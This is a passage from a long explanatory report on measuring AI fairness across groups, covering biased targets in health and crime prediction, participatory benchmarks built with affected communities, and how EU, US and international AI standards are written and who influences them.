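Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose. A count of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect target, since it omits undiagnosed illnesses.

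Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients whom doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, 48,772 more in total. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) later tested a way to find the least biased of several targets early on, using only 1,024 patients, though such a method can compare only targets that have been recorded.

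Crime data have a similar weakness. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but its evaluators could count only offences the authorities knew about. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high, and every fairness calculation based on it will be wrong.

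Biased reference answers can also create a gap where none exists. If raters wrongly label 10% of the harmless tweets in an unfamiliar dialect as abusive, a classifier that labels all those tweets correctly will appear to get 10% of them wrong. Developers who train the classifier to close this gap will teach it the raters' errors.

### Are group results still worth reporting?

Some researchers see these problems as a reason to stop treating gaps as evidence of unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel think comparing error rates between groups is a poor way to detect discrimination. They usually prefer to estimate everyone's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to all. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, the threshold is a 50% risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026)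 introduces the "unfairness tree", a tool that searches for groups of patients on whom a clinical model performs differently, but warns that such differences are not in themselves unfairness.

Members of the public seem to draw a similar distinction. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants judged it unfair to force equality when a gap reflected legitimate differences between the groups. The researchers argue that gaps caused by biased sampling or other limits of the data may justify correction. The participants' opinions suggest that a report should explain a gap as well as state its size, though they do not settle what is fair.

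Group results are still worth reporting, although these arguments count against crude readings of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel had to separate the results for women and men to show that COMPAS overstated women's risk. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed results by race, together with a second outcome to compare with cost. A single overall score would have revealed neither problem. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their weighted comparisons alongside ordinary group results.

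The arguments also apply much more strongly to forecasts than to many benchmark tasks. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend, but there is a definite answer to what a speaker said or whether two photographs show the same person. Differences in base rates cannot justify a speech recognition system that makes more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers saying the same words. Recording quality might explain part of such a gap, but evaluators can check whether it does.

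Even a gap that nobody can close is useful to know about. A doctor should rely less on a prediction that is right 60% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time, whatever the reason for the difference. The philosophers Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others.

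Anyone who reads about a gap between groups can ask:

- Is the gap too large to be due to chance?
- Which kind of error does it measure, and what happens to the people who suffer that error?
- Do the groups have different base rates, and would those alone produce a gap of this size?
- Who decided what counts as the right answer, and is that answer wrong more often for one group?
- Who is missing from the data, and why?
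- Does the gap shrink when the evaluator compares similar people, and is the characteristic used to match them itself a result of unfair treatment?
- Could better data or a better model raise the lower score without reducing the higher one?

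## Benchmarks built with the people affected

An insurer that reports a separate score for kidney patients may still never have asked a kidney patient what a good answer looks like. In participatory evaluation, the people affected help decide what to test, how to test it and by what criteria. Their influence can be small or large, as the insurer's triage chatbot shows:

| Degree of participation | What kidney patients would do | What the insurer would still decide |
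|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Share messages they have sent to the chatbot | Which messages to use, and the right answers |
| Judging outputs | Rate the chatbot's answers | The questions and the rating form |
| Writing criteria | List what a good answer must include or avoid | The subjects of the test |
| Choosing what to test | Put advice about painkillers on the list of subjects | Whether to act on a bad result |
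| Power over what follows | Delay the launch until the chatbot passes | Anything the agreement with patients leaves out |

Town planners have debated such differences in participation since 1969, when Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" that places delegated power above token consultation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects in which affected people or frontline staff could influence decisions, excluding ordinary user testing. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model.

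### Samiksha

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of how well chatbots answer Indian users' health questions. Three organisations ran the pilot between June and August 2025: Microsoft Research India; Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities; and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI.

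The researchers first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what makes an answer good or bad. They used the interviews to define eight subjects, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, plus a category for everything else.

Karya then recruited 15 paid workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They also adapted 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the scoring because many made little sense outside the original conversation. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", which probably meant Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

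Sarvam-M from India, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the 810 new questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and completeness without padding. They also chose between pairs of answers and recorded their reasons aloud. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M served as automated judges, making the same ratings and comparisons.

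Many of the questions are unlike anything in a medical exam. One person had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another had dengue and wanted to know whether papaya leaves would help. A third wrote that older women at home say babies should breastfeed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour, so a chatbot that automatically sided with the doctors would give bad advice unless they had a reason to wait. The person asking also has to deal with the relatives and the hospital, which a multiple-choice question about breastfeeding would not cover.

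The automated judges gave almost every answer close to full marks. People gave lower scores, which varied about four times as much relative to their average. All the judges, human and automated, ranked Llama last. People ranked Qwen3 first, as did Sarvam-M, which did not favour its own answers, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. For individual answers, the correlation between human and automated scores was only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two automated judges. A developer could therefore use automated judges to spot a clearly weak model, but not to find the individual answers users would dislike.

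The low correlation does not prove that the human raters were right. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks leaves little variation to compare, and the analysis does not report how closely the human raters agreed with each other. The workers also said they found accuracy hard to assess. Hamna and colleagues wrote no reference answers, partly because many of the questions have no single right answer and partly because writing good answers would take experts a lot of time. A fluent but dangerous answer could therefore score well with everyone. Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts judge accuracy and safety using separate criteria.

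The workers were a narrow group. They were aged 19 to 36, so the questions about old age came from younger people. Eleven of the 15 were women, and all but one had studied beyond high school. All of them used chatbots regularly, so nobody represented villagers who have never used one and might first try one in an emergency. The examples the workers received also influenced their questions, and one about snakebite led to several about rat bites.

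The civil-society organisations had more influence on the questions than on the scoring. They wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, consider a user's family situation and direct people to nearby care. But each test consisted of one question and one answer, so a chatbot could gain little by asking for more information. The four scoring criteria were also general enough to apply to almost any chatbot anywhere.

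The partners have since expanded the project, and *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, reports on a version in 11 languages. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, says the larger project covers farming, education and law as well as health and has collected more than 100,000 human evaluations.

### Rubrics for canes, drums and racing boats

Participants had more influence over the scoring in a study of AI-generated pictures. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that matter to its members.

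In online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs and judged whether each could represent the object to the public. The researchers wrote descriptions for the blind participants, who could also bring a sighted partner. Participants then listed the features that mattered most, and the researchers turned these into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

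Blind participants judged the pictures by imagining how they would use the objects. They rejected guide canes that looked like wooden walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use, and braille on a flat screen, which nobody could read by touch. They also had preferences that went beyond accuracy. Braille notetakers, portable devices for reading and writing braille, can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. The final rubric accepts both, but participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, partly because these support their campaign for investment in accessible technology.

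Developers commonly ask a language model to write the rubric instead. When Johnson and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, its rubric for the kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was close to the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black disc that gives the drum its tone.

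The researchers then used the community rubrics on 50 new images of each object, made by five image generators. One researcher scored each set by hand, and GPT-4o scored it automatically. The last column, calculated from the researchers' results, shows how often a judge that failed every image would have agreed with the researcher:

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image failed |
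|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Agreement was 78% to 88%, but for every object except the cane, a judge that never looked at the pictures would have agreed with the researcher at least as often. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots had a valid arrangement. A good rubric does not help much if the automated judge cannot see the features it covers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may do better.

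The rubrics, when scored by hand, matched the majority view on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers had built the rubrics from the same opinions. Participants disagreed on a third of the images, and the researchers left out highly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane could have red tape. In Britain, red bands on a white cane can signal that the user is deaf as well as blind, so the omission may matter most to deafblind people, a small minority of blind people. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested points risks repeating the dominant view.

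### Journalists

Professionals can face the same difficulties even though they know their work well and have employers who may buy the software. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) describe a one-day workshop they held with 23 people from US newsrooms, universities and related companies. The participants discussed in small groups how to test AI for six uses, such as summarising and fact-checking, and for six values, such as accuracy and transparency.

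The participants found it hard to define even what makes a good summary. A summary for readers has to hold their attention, while one for a reporter needs sources and must not be biased. Some participants wanted a standard journalism benchmark to put pressure on developers and help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model. Many others preferred a "cookbook" that each newsroom could adapt.

Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook, with three worked examples based on published investigations, including one into banned goods on Amazon. Each example contains data, instructions for the model and a scoring method, all of which a newsroom can change. Participants most trusted tests based on their own documents, but worried that AI companies would train on anything they published. They also said their organisations lacked the time and staff to build good test sets.

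The researchers invited people with experience of AI tools, so journalists who avoid AI had little say. Newspaper readers, who would be misled by a wrong summary, took no part, although some participants asked whether readers should help decide what counts as a good answer.

### Do developers act on the results?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs Weval, a free website where people can write their own tests of existing models. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a hypothetical doctor in Mumbai whose patient has joint pain, fatigue and hair loss. A chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections linked to poor sanitation, but overlooks autoimmune disease. The doctor could write a test describing such cases and what a good answer should include, and Weval would run it on popular models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP and local groups tested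 models on practical questions for voters. Most models gave generic, irrelevant replies, often even when the question included local context.

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute in the United States, wants to influence AI research while developers are still choosing their goals. It drew on the United Nations' development goals and a 2021 Ipsos poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, and concluded that food security was the public's top priority. Yet only 3.6% of the 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the UN goals dealt with hunger. Under Aspen Digital's 2025 plan, food specialists, community representatives and AI researchers would agree what new benchmarks should measure, and a public contest to build them would follow.

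The two programmes give people different kinds of influence. A poll gives thousands of people a very small say in the general goal, but developers cannot learn from it what a farmer needs from a chatbot. With Weval, one doctor can write an entire test, but nobody has to use it.

There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a particular model because of a test built with the people affected. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says its evaluations "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but does not name a model or describe a change. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was building tests of farming and legal advice with Karya and CIP, and that this work "will inform" improvements to future models. OpenAI reports that its models have improved on IndQA, but that is the company's own test, written by experts. The higher scores also do not show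 that the test caused the improvement.

Developers may have made changes without saying so. But the companies named in *Gender Shades* greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women within about a year, and outsiders could measure the change by repeating the test. CIP would make its claim easier to check by publishing the same kind of before-and-after results. CIP also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since its funders include Google.org and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

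### The participation ledger

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a public-sector record that would show what happened to each person's contribution. Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents how a square might look after rebuilding. A wheelchair user complains that the pictures leave out continuous accessible paths. With a participation ledger, the process would go like this:

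1. The city records the complaint, what the person has consented to and any payment due.
2. The supplier changes the system and links the change to the complaint.
3. The city and the supplier agree a "test of change", a fixed set of requests with a scoring rule, and run it on the system before and after the change.
4. They run the same test on every later version.
5. If a version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" asking the city to suspend that function until the supplier fixes it.
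6. If the test catches a fault, the person who complained earns "participation credits", which the city can convert into payment.

Software engineers already use repeatable tests to catch old faults that return. Suppose the wheelchair test has 50 requests. The original system draws a usable path in 10 of the pictures, and the corrected one does so in 45. If an updated version a year later draws a usable path in only 30, the city will know the fault is returning before anyone has to complain again.

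Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban-planning projects against the proposed record. Three projects did not report what they paid participants, and none fully explained the terms of consent or linked people's contributions to specific changes.

The ledger has not had a real trial. Mushkani has only shown that the data format can hold sample entries. A voucher would have force only if the city had written it into its contract or controlled the system itself. The records could expose people who complain, and payment for useful tests could attract poor-quality complaints. Even a well-run ledger would contain tests only for faults that somebody had reported, so residents who never complain would gain little from it.

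### Objections to participation

Critics of participatory projects warn of tokenism, or "validation theater", in which a community's involvement makes a product look legitimate without influencing it. No participant in Samiksha or the image study could make a developer act on the results. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation, not a transfer of power. Consultation can still improve a test, as the mistaken rubric for the braille notetaker shows. But organisers should tell people beforehand how much influence they will have, and companies should not present a workshop as a community's approval.

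Participation can also mean badly paid work. The five organisations that advised on Samiksha received nothing, although the researchers plan to pay such advisers as the project grows. Workers earned 10 rupees per question, so all 810 questions cost about 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. In the image study, participants received £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, about £5, in India. That fifteenfold gap is far larger than the difference in prices between the two countries. Paying people properly would remove much of this objection but make participation more expensive.

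Deciding who may speak for a community is harder. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, draw on political theory to point out that representation depends on a connection between the representative and the people represented. Blind people in Britain did not choose the ten participants in the image study and cannot replace them the way voters can replace a member of parliament. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat participants as experts on their own experience, not as delegates.

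Choosing participants in proportion to the population does not solve this problem either. Bergman and colleagues give the example of software that detects hate speech in Portuguese. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. A proportional panel of Portuguese speakers would consist mostly of Brazilians and might label a harmless sentence from Portugal as abuse. Bergman and colleagues recommend identifying which differences between communities affect the task and including each of those communities, whatever its size.

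The work involved limits how widely these methods can be used. The image study took 27 participants and several months of workshops to cover six objects, while a general-purpose model may have to serve thousands of communities. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a few community members to check a rubric written by a language model, and holding full workshops only if they find serious mistakes. In their study, this would probably have saved work on the saree and still exposed the errors about the braille notetaker, though the approach requires someone to decide which communities to ask.

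Tests that communities write separately are hard to compare. The image generators passed 12% of the time on the saree and never on the racing boat, but the boat's rubric has ten criteria and the saree's has five. If a generator met each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 33% of the time with five criteria and 11% with ten. We therefore cannot tell from the scores which object the generators draw better. A buyer in Kerala needs to know which generator draws the boat best, or whether a new version has improved, and the boat scores are enough for that.

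*Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes combining tests on Weval into overall leaderboards, which would make models easier to compare. But CIP would then have to decide how much each community's test counts, and a model could rank first while failing the test that one community wrote.

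## Who writes official standards

Companies give official standards more weight than tests built by communities, but patients, workers and other people outside industry have much less say in what the standards contain.

Most countries have a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the UK. ISO, which published the oximeter standard, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through these national members and share a committee on AI, called SC 42. A new international standard goes through roughly these steps:

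1. Someone proposes it, usually through a national body. The members vote on whether to start, and several must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes the text and tries to reach consensus.
3. The national members comment on the draft and vote. An ISO draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
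4. ISO or IEC publishes the text and usually sells it.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way. They open each draft to a public enquiry, then their national members hold a formal vote in which large countries count for more. Many of their standards come from the international bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites a December 2023 report in which 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO's and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC's.

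Suppose a kidney disease charity wants a European standard to make triage chatbots report results for its members. It can pay to join its national standards body, then send someone who understands both kidney disease and software testing to meetings for years. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels. One non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on a national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do any of the writing.

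### What the AI Act leaves to the standards

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data that providers use to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and statistically suited to the people the system is meant to be used on. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state the level and the metric in the instructions. But the Act does not specify how many kidney patients make a dataset representative, or what level of accuracy is appropriate.

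Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission requests them, CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission reviews the result. If it approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are then legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Companies may comply another way, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves, so most will probably follow the standard.

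The EU has used this method since 1985, mainly for product safety, for example to limit how easily toys catch fire. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how fast a doll burns, but they can't use measurement to decide how much worse a hiring tool should be allowed to treat one group than another. According to *Standardised bias?*, the standards bodies can either settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among people whose interests conflict, which may be impossible.

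The standards for the EU's AI Act are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the rules themselves until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The first harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, while the others were still in development.

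The draft standard that matters most to overlooked groups is prEN 18283, on bias, which opened for public comment in October. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that under the draft, providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, disability and age. For each risk, they must choose a fairness metric, justify the choice and set how much error they will tolerate before they run any tests. They must record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

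The European draft also requires the provider to show that its system is acceptable, rather than leaving others to prove that it isn't. Suppose a hiring tool finds 80% of the qualified men in a test and 78% of the qualified women, and its provider has set a tolerance of 10 points. With 100 qualified people of each sex, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, so the provider cannot show that the true gap is within the tolerance. With 1,000 of each, the margin is under 4 points, so the provider can show this. A small sample would make the draft's requirement harder to meet, which gives companies a reason to recruit more people from small groups for their tests. The British laboratory that tested police face recognition used a criterion that was easier to meet with a small sample.

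But the provider chose the 10-point tolerance. At 2 points, even the larger test would be too small, and at 20 points the smaller one would be enough. Napolitano adds that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, and that the bias profile goes only to the authorities. A rejected applicant will therefore not know what tolerance the provider chose.

The draft requires testing of a system's data and outputs, but only recommends testing its real-world effects. Those effects can be large. Napolitano cites an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics.

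### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21 and do not publish its members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
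| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the representatives, while most European companies had one.

This list is partial. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300, from more than 20 countries. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think its search was more likely to find some kinds of member than others. That seems doubtful, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, while civil servants have less reason to mention a committee there.

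In a February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, however, the European Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. A year before the reply, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many people answered or who counted as independent.

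How consultants are classified could explain much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with corporations, which gives business a 55% majority. If all 24 consultants called themselves independent, the corporate share of the same list would be 38%. Consultants do not have to disclose who pays them, and the committee's internal platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so neither label is clearly right.

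The number of experts matters less than who votes. National bodies cast the votes, and a large company can join several of these bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together, made similar points, and turned out to have the same line manager. Industry had more than half the members of the French and British national committees on AI, while civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 in Britain. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee agreed on.

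### Consumers, workers and everyone else

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to take part in setting standards. Each has one organisation to represent it, and none of these organisations has a vote. The Commission gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not only those for AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000.

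These organisations have more influence than their lack of votes suggests. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group on risk and quality management standards. The consumer body, ANEC, has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The environmental body mostly follows the work.

The list of four omits disabled people, ethnic minorities, migrants and patients, although the AI Act is meant to protect them from discrimination. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights are active in the committee anyway, but they have no guaranteed place. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) in March 2026 that civil society faces financial barriers and disabled people face inaccessible procedures,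 particularly in the national bodies. He wants an accountable public body to develop the standards the Commission requests, and pointed to the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as models.

The kidney charity's one cheaper option is to comment during the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can do this without joining a national body. But by then the experts have settled the structure of the text, and a comment may also come too late for the first edition. Under an emergency measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted to speed up the AI standards, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, companies could follow the first version for years before anyone acts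 on an objection to it.

### The case for expert drafting

The Commission defends industry's central role. Turning a law into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of those people work for the companies that build the systems. Those companies will also have to use the standards, which won't protect anyone if the tests are impossible to carry out. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the stricter conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

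JTC 21 may be unusually open for a standards committee. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and says the need for consensus among so many people is one reason for the delay. The Commission says far more civil society experts take part than in work on standards for other safety laws.

This is a good argument for involving industry, but a weaker one for letting it decide how much inequality is acceptable. An engineer can tell the committee how many test subjects it takes to detect a gap of 5 points, but a rejected applicant's opinion is worth as much as the engineer's on whether a gap of that size in hiring is tolerable. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw therefore propose dividing the work by subject. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry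 players, experts warn* reports that they want the Commission to set the standards for digital products itself, through "common specifications", when these cause serious political disagreement. The AI Act already allows this. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Free to read, but only when finished

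Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so for decades people had to pay to read rules with legal effects. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free copies of standards on subjects such as toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the court ruled in their favour, holding that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

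The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards on request once it has cited them in the Official Journal. A job applicant or a charity can therefore find out for free what a cited AI standard requires. CEN and CENELEC say they support free reading access but want to protect their copyright, which matters to their income. Free access may reduce funding for drafting, and if national bodies raised membership fees to make up the loss, small organisations would find it even harder to take part.

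The ruling does little to help people who want to influence a standard before it is final. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, was more cautious. She noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists of participants.

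Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards in July 2025. Her November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but she encouraged the Commission to press them to be more open. Some information is already easier to find. The AI Standards Hub describes a free website that tracks each AI Act standard. Tracking them previously required access to committee meetings or a search through fragments of minutes.

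### The United States

The US standards institute, NIST, publishes draft AI guidance online and accepts comments from anyone, with no membership fee. In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups used this process to ask for tests of racial steering. Commenting is much easier than joining a European working group, but NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and its staff decide what to do with the comments. NIST is also part of the executive branch, so a new president can change its aims.

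In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that many companies use. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued the same month, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

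The administration argues that diversity goals can make AI less accurate. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Critics reply that the government is imposing its own ideology in the name of neutrality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the order would lead companies to abandon their efforts to reduce bias, which would make their models less accurate.

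The historical pictures were a fault, but they are a poor reason to stop measuring results by group. A speech recognition system that makes more mistakes for Black speakers has an accuracy problem, and a company can test for it without adopting diversity as a goal. The order's two principles don't forbid such tests. The greater risk is that companies will drop the tests to avoid attention, given the political caution that one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described.

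American groups can easily comment on guidance, but the White House can redirect it. European groups struggle to join the standards committee, but its task is fixed by law and must cover discrimination, because Article 10 requires providers to deal with it.

### Countries that import standards

World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A small country thus avoids the cost of writing its own standards and can trade more easily, but it also adopts choices that other people made. For example, a manufacturer could meet the 2017 oximeter standard without testing the device on any dark-skinned volunteers, and a hospital in Ghana could then buy it with a certificate of compliance.

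A country may depart from an international standard that would not work for it if it has evidence, but few poor countries can pay for a trial with 150 volunteers. Joining ISO's work is difficult too. Every full member, including the United States and China, has one vote, but members vote only after a working group has written the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources describe SC 42 as almost exclusively the territory of large technology companies. A Huawei vice-president chaired it at the time, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Even Europe's consumer and labour bodies have no automatic right to attend.

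The AI Act will have a similar effect beyond Europe. An Indian company that sells hiring software to a German employer will have to meet the Act's requirements and will probably follow the harmonised standards, but India has no vote at CEN or CENELEC. Britain does, because BSI stayed a member after Brexit, so British companies can help write the standards for a law that does not apply in Britain.

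### Has wider participation changed a standard?

The best-documented change to the European AI standards concerns the meaning of "risk". ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, number 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to one expert on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but in 42001, risk means risk to the organisation. A company using that definition could weigh harm to people's rights against its own lost profits.

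After more than a year of argument, the European committee agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The Commission separately ruled 42001 unsuitable. The working group that SBS leads produced the resulting quality management standard, which the Commission cited in October 2026.

This shows that a text can change when it moves to a committee with different members and a legal duty to protect people. It is less clear how much the wider membership contributed. The same expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until the question came up in JTC 21, which suggests that the new setting mattered. But the Act's wording ruled out the old definition, and the Commission would have refused to cite a standard that used it. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but they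 didn't point to a particular clause. Such claims are hard to check because the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from seeing who proposed which words.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four and make it easier for small firms to take part. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and lists new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness among its provisions. Small firms are less satisfied. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business organisations support the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation.

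Faster procedures can make it harder for some groups to participate. A company with a standards department can answer a draft in a month, while a charity may need that long to find someone who understands it. ANEC accepts that standards should be ready on time, but insists that faster procedures must not make the process less inclusive or transparent. The emergency measure for the AI standards saved time by postponing public comment. Publishing each comment with the committee's answer would take little extra time, since the committee has to consider the comments anyway. The kidney charity could then see whether its objection had changed anything.
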